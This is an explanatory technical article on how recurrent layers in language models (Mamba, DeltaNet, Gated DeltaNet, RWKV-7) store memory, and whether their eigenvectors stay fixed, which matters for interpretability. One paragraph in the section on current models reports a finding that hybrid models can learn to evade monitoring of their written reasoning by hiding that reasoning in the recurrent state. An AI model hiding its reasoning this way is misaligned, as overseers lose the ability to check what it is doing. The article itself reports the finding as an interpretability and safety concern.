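# Fixed and changing eigenvectors in recurrent language models: Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and their interpretability

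## Recurrent memory and what a basis for it means

A recurrent language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory called the state. At each token, it multiplies the state by a matrix called the transition, then adds new information. In Mamba, a family of recurrent layers from 2023, each token changes how fast parts of the memory fade, but the directions along which they fade are fixed after training. In DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, the directions also change from token to token. This difference matters for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes by inspecting its internal numbers, because fixed directions provide the same coordinate system for the memory on every text.

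Most large language models are transformers. Their attention layers store a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token and compare the current token with all of them, so memory use grows with the length of the text and computation grows with the square of that length. A recurrent layer avoids both kinds of growth by keeping a state of fixed size, but that state is not guaranteed to retain any particular earlier token.

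### The update

In the simplest case the state is a vector h_t of n numbers, and the layer updates it by

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t

where A_t is the n × n transition and b_t is the vector that the layer writes at token t. The layer computes both from the current token's representation, so different texts produce different matrices. A linear map then reads the state to give the output, y_t = C_t h_t.

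Because the update is linear in the state, the state can be written out in full. Starting from zero, three tokens give

h_3 = b_3 + A_3 b_2 + A_3 A_2 b_1.

A_2 and then A_3 act on the first token's write before it reaches the output. In general, a write b_i made at token i has become A_t A_{t−1} … A_{i+1} b_i by token t. All of the layer's forgetting happens in these products, which may contain thousands of matrices. Matrices that aren't diagonal mix the coordinates of the write. If every matrix is diagonal (zero off the main diagonal), the product is easy to follow because each coordinate is only multiplied by its own sequence of numbers.

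### A matrix state as a key-value store

Many current recurrent layers hold a matrix instead of a vector. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, derive this form from attention. An attention layer computes a query q_t for the current token, scores each earlier key k_i by the exponential of the dot product k_iᵀq_t, and outputs the average of the values v_i weighted by those scores. Linear attention drops the exponential and, in its simplified form, the normalization. The output is then Σ v_i (k_iᵀ q_t), and regrouping the brackets gives (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q_t. The sum in brackets no longer involves the query, so the layer can accumulate it as it goes:

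S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,  o_t = S_t q_t.

The first formula writes a value to the memory at the address given by the key, and the second reads from the address given by the query. Suppose the layer writes the value (5, 2) at the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 7) at the key (0, 1). A query equal to the first key returns (5, 2). If the second key were (0.6, 0.8), it would overlap with the first, and the same query would return (5.6, 6.2), which is the first value plus 0.6 times the second. Yang and colleagues note that a purely additive memory runs into such collisions once the text is longer than d tokens, because a space of d dimensions can hold only d keys at right angles to one another.

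Later designs therefore remove old content before they add new content. Some shrink the whole state at each token. Others use the delta rule, which reads what is stored at a key and writes back only a correction. In both cases the old state acquires a transition:

S_t = S_{t−1} A_t + (new write).

The transition multiplies the state on the right, so it acts on the key dimension. Each row of S_t holds one coordinate of the values and follows the vector recurrence of the previous section, with the same transition (transposed) for every row. A state with 128 value rows is therefore equivalent to 128 vector memories running in parallel, and choosing a basis for the memory's dynamics means choosing a basis for key space. Some code, including Qwen's, stores the transpose of S, which only swaps rows and columns.

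The key-value reading is exact in *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026), which adds a RISC-V processor to Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, as 11 extra layers with compiled weights. The processor uses Gated DeltaNet states as its working memory. Agrawal switched off decay, made every write replace the old content completely, and used keys with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each key addresses exactly one column of S. The processor ran 18 million instructions without an error. Unmodified Qwen3.5 does not keep exact values this way. Nothing forces trained keys to line up with the columns, so a single column may hold fragments of many stored items.

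### Eigenvectors, changes of basis and commuting matrices

The matrix A with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) changes the direction of most vectors. For instance, it sends (3, 1) to (2.3, 1.3). But it only rescales (1, 1) and (1, −1), sending them to (0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, −0.5). A vector that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector of that matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5.

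The two eigenvectors can also serve as axes. The vector (3, 1) is 2 times (1, 1) plus 1 times (1, −1), so its coordinates on these axes are 2 and 1. Multiplying by A changes them to 1.8 and 0.5. A is diagonal in this basis, which is called an eigenbasis because it consists of eigenvectors. Some matrices have no eigenbasis, and some have one only if complex numbers are allowed. If A were the transition at every token, the memory would have two independent modes. After ten tokens, the first would retain about 35% of its content and the second about 0.1%.

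The next token may select a different matrix, A′, with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, but its eigenvectors are again (1, 1) and (1, −1). Applying A and A′ in either order multiplies the first mode by 0.72 and the second by 0.1, so the matrices commute. The same two modes describe the memory whichever matrix a token selects.

A third matrix, B, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), leaves one direction unchanged and halves the direction at right angles to it, which is the form of a DeltaNet transition. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The product AB has rows (0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.35), while BA has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.35), so their difference AB − BA, the commutator, is not zero. Matrices that each have an eigenbasis can share one if and only if they commute, so A and B cannot share one. In terms of the old modes, B sends (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), which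 is 0.75 of the first mode plus 0.25 of the second. B therefore moves some content from the slow mode to the fast one, and how much of it survives a stretch of text depends on the order in which A and B occur.

### Why a basis needs a reason

A single coordinate of the state may have no role of its own in the computation. If so, it makes little sense to name that coordinate after what the texts on which it is large have in common. For any invertible matrix R, we can replace the state h by Rh, each transition A_t by R A_t R⁻¹, each write b_t by R b_t and each read C_t by C_t R⁻¹. The R⁻¹ cancels the R in the output, so the layer's output is the same on every text, although the numbers in its state are different. A matrix state S allows the same kind of change when R is a rotation. Rotating all keys and queries by R turns S into SRᵀ, and the output SRᵀRq equals Sq. Two people who each labelled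 the seventh coordinate in one version would be labelling different quantities, and the model's behaviour could not show which of them was right.

A coordinate is worth studying on its own only if something in the architecture singles it out. Interpretability researchers call a basis of such coordinates privileged. The usual cause is an operation that acts on each coordinate separately, such as the nonlinear function that a transformer applies to each of its neurons. Rotating the neurons' activations before applying this function gives a different result from rotating them afterwards.

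Elementwise decay is the obvious candidate for what singles out a basis for a recurrent state. If every transition is diagonal, each coordinate decays at its own rate and the coordinates never mix. Rotating the basis would generally make them mix. If every pair of coordinates decays at different rates on at least one token, the only changes of basis that keep all the transitions diagonal are reordering and rescaling, and neither affects what an interpreter would call a coordinate.

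Decay singles out a basis only when parts of the state decay at different rates. If one number α shrinks the entire state, the transition is α times the identity matrix, which is the same in every basis. Mamba-2 decays its state this way within each head (one of the parallel memories that make up a layer), so its decay gives no reason to prefer one basis over another. The decay gate of Gated DeltaNet is also a single number per head.

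The other qualification concerns operations outside the transition. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a Gated DeltaNet layer that applies an elementwise nonlinearity to keys and queries before normalizing their length, and multiplies each coordinate of the output by a separate gate. These steps single out coordinates on both the key side and the value side, which gives an interpreter a reason to look at how a key is composed. But they don't keep stored content in the same coordinates, because the delta-rule transition mixes any two key coordinates in which the current key is nonzero. Agrawal's processor avoids this mixing because each of its keys has only one nonzero entry, which makes its transitions diagonal.

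Even a privileged basis is only a reason to look. Training may still spread one concept over many coordinates or pack several into one.

In Mamba, one set of coordinates describes the memory on every text, because the token only rescales a learned diagonal matrix. Delta-rule models generally have no such set, because each transition acts along the direction of the current key, and keys differ between tokens. In these models, a statement such as "this coordinate loses half its content every twenty tokens" has no stable meaning, because other coordinates feed into it at a rate that depends on the text. Someone interpreting these models has to recompute the coordinates at every token from the text so far, or describe the memory without coordinates.

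### Recurrent layers in current models

Delta-rule layers now make up most of the depth of several leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all of these models are hybrids, with occasional attention layers among the recurrent ones. The Qwen Team explains that hybrids keep some attention because it retrieves individual earlier tokens directly, which a fixed-size memory can hardly do exactly.

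Alibaba's Qwen models are the most prominent case. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 combine Gated DeltaNet with attention, and Sebastian Raschka, who writes on model architectures, traces the same pattern of three recurrent layers to one attention layer back to Qwen3-Next. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of the first open Qwen4 weights on 4 December 2026. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, 30 of the 40 layers are Gated DeltaNet, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the model card. The larger Qwen4-Max, available only as a paid service, has the same architecture.

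The Qwen Team also compared the designs directly by training three 28-layer models with 25 billion parameters each on 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one of these hybrids used Gated DeltaNet and the other used attention limited to the last 128 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8% across nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for full attention and 51.2% for the short-window hybrid, and it beat full attention on every benchmark except one coding test. The team caution that the comparison does not isolate which component causes each gain, but on these results a developer choosing among the three has little reason to give up the recurrent layers.

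Moonshot, another Chinese developer, uses Kimi Delta Attention, which refines Gated DeltaNet by giving each key coordinate its own decay rate. According to Kimi (2026), its Kimi K3 was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* compares K3 with the November 2026 version, K3.1 Pro. In the newer version, Moonshot replaced the attention mechanism in all 24 attention layers and kept the 69 recurrent layers. Alibaba made a similar change between Qwen3.5 and Qwen4, replacing full attention with sparse attention and keeping Gated DeltaNet.

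Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2, a descendant of Mamba, so current systems include both kinds of memory.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Eigenvectors of the transition | Layer counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | Gated DeltaNet | 36 | 12 | change with the token | Raschka |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | Gated DeltaNet | 45 | 15 | change with the token | Raschka |
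| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Gated DeltaNet | 30 | 10 | change with the token | PyTorchKR |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 20 | 7 | change with the token | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 | 24 | change with the token | Raschka |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 23 | 6 | fixed | Raschka |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mamba-2 | 40 | 8 | fixed | Raschka |

The Nemotron counts leave out feed-forward layers, which Nvidia lists separately.

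Reading these states matters for safety. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading the intermediate steps that the models write out, but a recurrent state carries information from token to token without that information being written out. In a follow-up to the processor experiment, Agrawal reports that hybrid models can learn to evade this kind of monitoring by hiding reasoning in the recurrent state.

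## How Mamba's step size changes eigenvalues and not eigenvectors

Mamba-1, the original Mamba layer, computes every transition from one learned matrix, so its eigenvectors stay fixed. Each token affects only how long this matrix is applied.

### The update for one channel

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built the layer from state space models, which describe a memory that changes continuously in time. The layer's input consists of many channels, each carrying one number per token, and each channel has its own state vector h of N numbers. When no input arrives, the state follows the differential equation h′ = Ah, where A is an N × N matrix. After a time Δ, the solution of this equation is the old state multiplied by the matrix exponential exp(ΔA). Adding a write and a read gives the update for one channel:

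h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t,  y_t = C_tᵀ h_t.

Here x_t is the channel's input, the vector B_t distributes that input over the state, and C_t reads the state out. The layer computes B_t, C_t and the step size Δ_t from the current token. A is a learned parameter that doesn't depend on the token, and each channel has its own. Gu and Dao also made A diagonal with negative entries, so coordinate i of the state shrinks by the factor exp(Δ_t A_i) and receives nothing from the other coordinates.

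The layer computes the step size by applying a linear function to the token's representation and passing the result z through softplus, log(1 + e^z), which makes it positive. In the smallest case, with N = 1 and A = −1, the retention factor is exp(−log(1 + e^z)) = 1/(1 + e^z), which is one minus the sigmoid of z. Gu and Dao point out that this is the forget gate of older recurrent networks. As the step size grows from near 0, the retention factor falls from near 1 toward 0, so the layer keeps less of its previous state.

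The released code computes the write as Δ_t B_t x_t, which is simpler than the formula in the 2023 paper. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) later derived the simpler version from an approximation it calls exponential-Euler. For A = −1 and Δ = 1, the simpler version gives the new input a weight of 1 instead of the 2023 formula's 0.63. Both versions use the transition exp(Δ_t A), so the difference doesn't affect the eigenvectors.

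Gu and Dao considered computing A from the token as well. They decided against it because A affects the decay only through the product ΔA, so a token-dependent Δ already makes the decay depend on the token. The simpler design was enough for selective copying, in which a model has to reproduce tokens scattered at random among filler. A layer with no token-dependent parameters scored 18.3%, and one with token-dependent Δ, B and C scored 97.0%. But a single step size cannot change the entries of A relative to one another, as a token-dependent A could.

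### Why the eigenvectors stay the same

With a diagonal A, the eigenvectors are simply the coordinate axes. The same result holds for any A that has an eigenbasis. Write such a matrix as A = VΛV⁻¹, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues. The matrix exponential is the series

exp(ΔA) = I + ΔA + (ΔA)²/2 + (ΔA)³/6 + …

In each power of A, the inner factors cancel. For example, A² = VΛV⁻¹VΛV⁻¹ = VΛ²V⁻¹. Every term therefore has V on the left and V⁻¹ on the right, and taking them outside the sum gives

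exp(ΔA) = V exp(ΔΛ) V⁻¹.

The step size appears only in the middle factor, which holds the eigenvalues.

For example, the matrix A with rows (−2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −2.5) has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues −1 and −4. A step of 0.1 produces a transition with rows (0.788, 0.117) and (0.117, 0.788). A step of 1 produces one with rows (0.193, 0.175) and (0.175, 0.193). The two transitions differ in all four entries but have the same eigenvectors as A.

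Assuming that A has an eigenbasis excludes very few matrices. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) notes that any real square matrix can be made diagonalizable over the complex numbers by an arbitrarily small change to its entries. A model with one fixed matrix therefore loses almost nothing by using a diagonal A, provided the diagonal entries can be complex. Restricting them to real numbers rules out rotation.

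### The step size as a clock

In its eigenbasis, the matrix above is diag(−1, −4). A step of 0.1 multiplies the slow mode by 0.905 and the fast mode by 0.670, and a step of 1 multiplies them by 0.368 and 0.018. For any step size, the fast mode's factor is the fourth power of the slow mode's, so if we plot the logarithm of the fast factor against that of the slow one, every token falls on the same line of slope 4. The step size determines only how far along the line the token lies.

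Within a channel, a token therefore cannot erase more of the slow mode than of the fast one. For example, no token can halve the slow mode while keeping 90% of the fast one. Clearing 95% of the slow mode takes a step size of 3, which leaves about six millionths of the fast mode.

Larger channels work the same way. Gu and Dao start training with the entries of A at −1, −2, −3 and so on, so a channel with 16 modes begins with the retention factors r, r², …, r¹⁶, where r = exp(−Δ). They set the initial step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. At a step size of 0.001, the slowest mode loses half its content in about 693 tokens and the fastest in about 43. At 0.1, the slowest takes about 7 tokens and the fastest less than half a token. Training changes A, but once training ends, the ratios between a channel's decay rates are the same on every text.

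Over several tokens, only the sum of the step sizes matters for decay. The transitions commute, so multiplying them adds their exponents, and Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, write the product over any stretch of text as a single exponential of the summed steps. Steps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, in any order, shrink old content exactly as much as one step of 1. If τ_t is the sum of all step sizes up to token t, then the whole state is

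h_t = Σ_i exp((τ_t − τ_i)A) Δ_i B_i x_i.

The age of a write, τ_t − τ_i, alone determines how much of the write remains in each mode. The sum τ_t acts as the channel's internal clock. Uninformative tokens can advance it very little, and a sentence boundary could advance it a lot.

Other papers also treat the step size as time. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) interprets Δ_t as the processing time of word t and compares it with how long people take to read the word. "Processing time" is a metaphor, since Mamba performs the same amount of computation for every token. *SurgicalMamba* (2026), a model that recognizes the phases of an operation from video, multiplies the step size by a learned factor and treats this as a change of time variable. The factor increases the step size near the boundary between two phases, where the model needs to forget, and leaves it unchanged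 elsewhere.

The step size Δ_t also multiplies the write. A token with a large step therefore decays the existing state more and adds its own content with more weight. The layer can offset the added weight by computing a smaller B_t.

*Train What You Run* (2026) describes a kind of decay that no step size can produce. The method trains a model to skip tokens, and during training each token has some probability of being kept. In the example above, if a token with a step size of 1 has an even chance of being skipped, the average retention factors are 0.684 and 0.509. The ratio of their logarithms is about 1.8, whereas every step size gives a ratio of 4. Halving the step size gives factors of 0.607 and 0.135, which erases far more of the fast mode.

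The ratios between decay rates may also matter for long texts, on which Mamba models do much worse than on texts of the length used in training. Earlier remedies rescaled the step sizes Δ, which changes all the decay rates by the same factor. Lu and colleagues instead rescale A, bringing the slowest and fastest decay rates closer together, and report improvements where rescaling Δ fails. This is consistent with the ratios being part of the problem but doesn't establish it, because rescaling Δ also changes the strength of the writes.

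### Separate decay rates on the same axes

A fixed eigenbasis doesn't require a single clock. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, use the update

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t) + v_t k_tᵀ,

where the token supplies a separate retention factor, between 0 and 1, for each key coordinate. A token can now retain half of one coordinate and 90% of another. The logarithms of the factors no longer have to lie on a line, but every transition is still diagonal in the same coordinates. RWKV-6, the predecessor of RWKV-7, has a gate of this form too.

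The layer reduces the token's representation to 16 numbers and computes all the factors from those, so the factors are not completely independent. It also raises each factor to the power 1/16 to encourage slow forgetting, so a gate value of 0.5 retains about 96% of the old content.

The published comparison doesn't clearly show whether this extra freedom helps. Yang and colleagues trained gated linear attention and Mamba-1 on the same data. On a set of language benchmarks, Mamba averaged 41.8% and gated linear attention 41.5% at 340 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, Mamba averaged 50.0% and gated linear attention 51.0%. Gated linear attention did much better at extracting information from documents, scoring 19.9% against Mamba's 6.2% on one such test at the larger size. But its state is also larger, which Yang and colleagues point to as its advantage over Mamba.

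### Mamba-2 has a fixed eigenbasis but not a unique one

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified the transition further. In Mamba-2, each head has a single learned negative number a in place of the diagonal matrix, and its update is

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + Δ_t x_t B_tᵀ,  α_t = exp(Δ_t a).

The input x_t is now a vector of 64 or 128 values, and B_t acts as the key. Dao and Gu accept a slight loss of expressive power in return for speed. A scalar decay lets the hardware do most of the computation as large matrix multiplications, which made their implementation 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba-1's and allowed much larger states. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026), which describes optimized code for Nvidia's processors, gives the same update.

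Mamba-2's transition matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix, so every basis is an eigenbasis. Its eigenbasis is therefore fixed but not unique.

In Mamba-1, a channel's eigenbasis is unique, apart from the order and scale of its axes, if all the entries of A are different. If two entries are equal, they stay equal at every token, because the step size multiplies both by the same number. Any two independent directions in the plane of those modes can then serve as axes.

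In Mamba-2, decay still differs between heads, since each head has its own a and step size. Lu and colleagues plotted the retention factors at a step size of 1 for all 48 layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, and every layer had some factors close to 0 and others close to 1. So Mamba-2 spreads across the heads of a layer the range of timescales that Mamba-1 can hold within a single channel.

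The coordinates within a head may still be special for a reason other than decay. By default, Mamba-2 applies a nonlinear function called Swish to each entry of B_t and C_t separately. This is a weak reason to prefer those coordinates, because when Dao and Gu removed Swish from a small model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell slightly, from 11.66 to 11.58.

### Mamba-3 turns the state within fixed planes

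Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 can only shrink what they store. Mamba-3 can also rotate it. Lahoti and colleagues made the diagonal entries of A complex, and multiplying by a complex number both rescales and turns. In real numbers, the state consists of pairs of coordinates, and the transition for each pair is

ρ_t R(φ_t), where R(φ) has rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ).

All pairs in a head share the retention factor ρ_t. Each pair has its own angle φ_t, which is the step size multiplied by a rotation rate that the layer computes from the token.

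Suppose one token retains 0.9 of the state and turns a pair by 30 degrees, and the next retains 0.8 and turns it by 60 degrees. The vector (1, 0) becomes (0.779, 0.45) and then (0, 0.72). Reversing the tokens gives the same result, because retention factors multiply and angles add in any order.

Unless the angle is a multiple of 180 degrees, the rotation changes the direction of every real vector in the plane, so the transition has no real eigenvectors there. For every angle, (1, −i) and (1, i) are complex eigenvectors, which R(φ) multiplies by e^{iφ} and e^{−iφ} respectively. These vectors don't depend on ρ or φ, so the token affects only the eigenvalues of the transition, ρe^{iφ} and ρe^{−iφ}. Mamba-3 therefore has a fixed eigenbasis over the complex numbers but not over the real numbers.

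The plane is the natural unit for interpretation. Each token multiplies the length of the stored vector in a plane by ρ_t and advances its angle by φ_t. The plane's two real coordinates don't have separate decay rates, because a quarter turn moves all the content of one into the other. The planes are unique if every two planes turn by angles of different sizes on at least one token, but the axes within a plane are not, because turning both by the same amount leaves R(φ) unchanged. Rotation therefore restores in Mamba-3 some of the structure that scalar decay removed from Mamba-2.

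Trained models use the rotation. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, set the rotation angles to zero in groups of consecutive layers in 1.5-billion-parameter models. Accuracy fell substantially on a test of predicting a word from the passage before it, but changed only modestly on recalling facts. Without rotation, the states also grew larger, and their old content pointed more nearly in the same direction as the new writes.

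In Mamba-3, the eigenvectors stay fixed even though the layers compute both the decay and the rotation rate in A from the token. Lahoti and colleagues found that token-dependent decay performed about as well as learned constants, and adopted it for consistency with the other parameters. Because A now varies, the argument from a constant V no longer applies directly. The eigenvectors stay fixed because, in each plane, A is always a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of a quarter turn, and all such matrices commute. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a blog post by the model's developers, explains that this lets them separate the scaling from the rotation and then move the rotation into the reads and writes. With an unrestricted complex matrix, the two would not separate.

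Liang and Song show that within one token's interval, a Mamba-3 plane behaves like a weight on a spring with friction, and they rewrite it using the weight's position and velocity as coordinates. If a is the rate of decay and ν the rate of rotation, the matrix in these coordinates has rows (0, 1) and (−(a² + ν²), −2a). Its eigenvectors are (1, −a + iν) and (1, −a − iν), which change whenever the token changes a or ν. Unlike the original pair of coordinates, which is valid for the whole text, the spring coordinates are valid for only one token at a time.

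### Writes and reads still change with every token

A fixed eigenbasis describes only what happens to content after it has been written to memory. B_t, which the model also computes from the token, determines where the content goes, so the same kind of information need not always go to the same place. In the example with A = diag(−1, −4), a token with B_t = (1, 0) writes only to the slow mode, and one with B_t = (0, 1) writes only to the fast mode. After the clock advances by 1, 37% of the first write and 2% of the second remain. The same word can produce different write vectors in different sentences, because its representation in the deeper layers depends on the context. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, found that the modes carrying a layer's output change from text to text, mainly because of B_t and hardly at all because of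 Δ_t.

A write can also cover several modes, in which case its direction changes as it decays, even though the eigenvectors stay fixed. With B_t = (1, 1), the content starts at 45 degrees to both axes. By the time the clock has advanced by 1, its two components have shrunk to 0.368 and 0.018 of their original values, which leaves it only 3 degrees from the slow axis. In a Mamba-2 head, the same content would shrink without changing direction.

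In Mamba-1, all channels in a layer share the same B_t and C_t, but each has its own A. A token that writes strongly to the third mode therefore does so in every channel that has an input, but that mode may decay slowly in one channel and quickly in another.

Reading depends on the token in the same way. The contribution of token i to a channel's output at token t is

Σ_n C_{t,n} exp((τ_t − τ_i)A_n) B_{i,n} Δ_i x_i,

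with one term for each mode n. Content can remain in a mode for a long time without affecting the output, because the intervening tokens have a zero or small entry for that mode in C_t. If a later token has a large entry there, the content reappears in the output, reduced by exactly the decay of that one mode.

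## When one basis serves every input

Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 keep their eigenvectors fixed for different reasons, but one criterion applies to all three and to every other layer whose update is linear in the state. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) uses this criterion to classify about twenty published architectures.

### The criterion and its proof

Collect every transition that a layer can produce, at any position in any text. The layer has a fixed eigenbasis if one invertible matrix Q makes Q⁻¹AQ diagonal for every transition A in this collection. The columns of Q are then the shared eigenvectors. Such a Q exists exactly when two conditions hold:

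- every transition is diagonalizable, meaning that it has an eigenbasis of its own
- every pair of transitions commutes.

Rochau takes this classical theorem from Horn and Johnson's textbook *Matrix Analysis*. Rochau's contribution is to apply it to everything a layer can do on any input.

One direction of the proof assumes that a single matrix Q diagonalizes both A and A′. Then A = QΛQ⁻¹ and A′ = QΛ′Q⁻¹, where Λ and Λ′ are diagonal and the columns of Q are an eigenbasis for both A and A′. Multiplying gives AA′ = QΛΛ′Q⁻¹ and A′A = QΛ′ΛQ⁻¹. Diagonal matrices multiply entry by entry, so ΛΛ′ = Λ′Λ, and therefore AA′ = A′A.

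For the other direction, suppose that A and A′ commute and that each has an eigenbasis. Take any vector w that A scales by a number λ. Using the eigenbasis of A′, write w as a sum w_1 + w_2 + …, where A′ scales each piece w_j by a different number μ_j. Because the matrices commute,

A′(Aw_j) = A(A′w_j) = μ_j(Aw_j),

so Aw_j is again a vector that A′ scales by μ_j. The vectors Aw_j add up to Aw, which is λw, and so do the vectors λw_j. A vector splits into such pieces in only one way, so Aw_j = λw_j. Each piece is therefore an eigenvector of both matrices. Every vector is a sum of eigenvectors of A, and each of those is a sum of shared eigenvectors, so the shared eigenvectors span the space and supply the columns of Q.

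A third transition splits the pieces again in the same way. A layer can produce infinitely many transitions, but in n dimensions at most n² of them are linearly independent. The others are linear combinations of these, so a basis that diagonalizes the independent ones also diagonalizes the rest.

The criterion doesn't depend on writes or reads, because the eigenvector matrix Q is the same at every token. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that the layer's input and output maps can absorb such a fixed matrix. A fixed eigenbasis does restrict the layer's transitions, which have to commute. This limits the model to operations whose order doesn't matter.

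### Each condition can fail without the other

Let A be the matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1), and let a step size select the transition exp(ΔA), as in Mamba. We can write A as −I + N, where N has a single 1 in its upper right corner. Since N² = 0, the series for exp(ΔN) stops after two terms, and

exp(ΔA) = e^{−Δ}(I + ΔN).

This transition has rows (e^{−Δ}, Δe^{−Δ}) and (0, e^{−Δ}). Two such transitions commute, because their product in either order is the transition for the summed step size. But each has only one direction of eigenvectors, (1, 0), even over the complex numbers, so its eigenvectors don't span the plane. The memory has a clock, as Mamba's does, but it doesn't have two independent modes. Content in the second coordinate feeds into the first. After a write of (0, 1), the first coordinate rises from 0 to 0.37 as the clock advances by 1 and then fades, whereas a mode with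 its own decay rate would fade from the start.

H3, a recurrent layer from 2023, includes a memory that moves each coordinate's content to the next coordinate at every token and drops the content of the last. Rochau classifies this shift as non-diagonalizable, which means it has no eigenbasis. The memory is still easy to interpret, because each coordinate always holds the input from a fixed number of tokens back. So the lack of an eigenbasis doesn't by itself make a memory hard to interpret.

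Rotations of a plane, as in Mamba-3, commute but generally have only complex eigenvectors, so they meet the criterion over the complex numbers but not over the real numbers. Rochau also gives the condition in real terms. A family of real transitions shares a complex eigenbasis exactly when one fixed change of basis splits the space into lines and planes such that every transition scales each line and scales and rotates each plane. Rotations in different planes generally don't share an eigenbasis because they don't commute. For example, in three dimensions, a quarter turn about the x-axis followed by a quarter turn about the z-axis sends (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0), while the same turns in the opposite order send it to (0, −1, 0).

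Every symmetric matrix has an eigenbasis, but two symmetric matrices may not share one. Rochau's example uses the matrices M, with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and M′, with rows (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75). M halves vectors along (1, 0), M′ halves vectors along (1, 1), and each leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. Both could be DeltaNet transitions, for keys 45 degrees apart. The commutator MM′ − M′M has rows (0, 0.125) and (−0.125, 0). Because it is nonzero, no basis makes both matrices diagonal.

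M and M′ both have eigenvalues 0.5 and 1. If they shared an eigenbasis, each eigenvalue of MM′ would be an eigenvalue of M times an eigenvalue of M′, so it would be 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The actual eigenvalues are 0.82 and 0.30. We therefore cannot work out how strongly the two tokens together shrink the memory just from how strongly each token shrinks its own eigenvectors.

### What survives a small change

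If two matrices don't commute, they still won't after a small enough change to each, because the entries of their commutator vary continuously with the entries of the matrices. For example, M and M′ still don't commute if the change to each matrix shifts its output for every vector of length 1 by at most 0.03.

A matrix without an eigenbasis may gain one after a very slight change. If we replace the last entry of A, −1, with −1.01, the matrix has two independent eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, −0.01), and every transition exp(ΔA) shares them. Over the real numbers, a small change doesn't always produce an eigenbasis, because some matrices, such as a rotation by 30 degrees, have non-real eigenvalues, and so does every real matrix close enough to them.

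The repaired matrix is of little use for interpreting the model, though, because its eigenvectors are only about half a degree apart. A write of (0, 1) becomes 100 units of one mode and −100 units of the other, so the memory holds the small difference between two large numbers. Rochau generalizes this warning. On any finite text, diagonal models can approximate the outputs of a constant non-diagonalizable transition as closely as one likes, but their coordinates may not converge even though the outputs do.

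Small independent changes to two commuting matrices almost always stop them from commuting, so a trained layer that is free to use other transitions is unlikely to acquire an exact fixed eigenbasis by accident. Mamba has one because its formula requires every transition to have the same eigenvectors.

### How the published architectures divide

According to Rochau, a layer lacks a fixed eigenbasis exactly when some transition has no eigenbasis of its own or some pair of transitions doesn't commute. The table gives part of the resulting classification. The layers not mentioned earlier are other recurrent layers published between 2023 and 2025.

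| The layer's transitions | Architectures | What a token does to old content |
|---|---|---|
| share a real eigenbasis | Mamba-1, Mamba-2, gated linear attention, mLSTM, RG-LRU, HGRN2 | rescales each coordinate |
| share a complex eigenbasis | Mamba-3, RetNet, S5, LRU, AUSSM | rotates it in fixed planes, usually with decay |
| commute but have no eigenbasis | H3's shift memory | moves it along a chain of coordinates |
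| do not commute | DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, DeltaProduct, RWKV-7 | changes it along a direction that depends on the token |

The last row describes what these architectures can do with typical weights. A model belongs there if even one pair of its transitions does not commute, and Rochau constructs such pairs for each of the four. Particular weights can still produce a fixed eigenbasis. For example, DeltaNet's transitions all commute if every pair of keys is either parallel or perpendicular, as in Agrawal's processor.

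The classification of S4, a forerunner of Mamba, also depends on its weights. S4 uses the same transition matrix at every token, so its transitions always commute, and one basis serves every input if that matrix has an eigenbasis. The matrix has one at the start of training and almost always keeps one, although this is not guaranteed.

AUSSM rotates its state without any decay. In *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs*, Karuvally, Keller and colleagues (2025) assume that all the model's rotation matrices share an eigenbasis, because their fast training algorithm requires it. They list this assumption as a limitation because it restricts the formal languages that the model can recognize.

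### A basis that moves with the text

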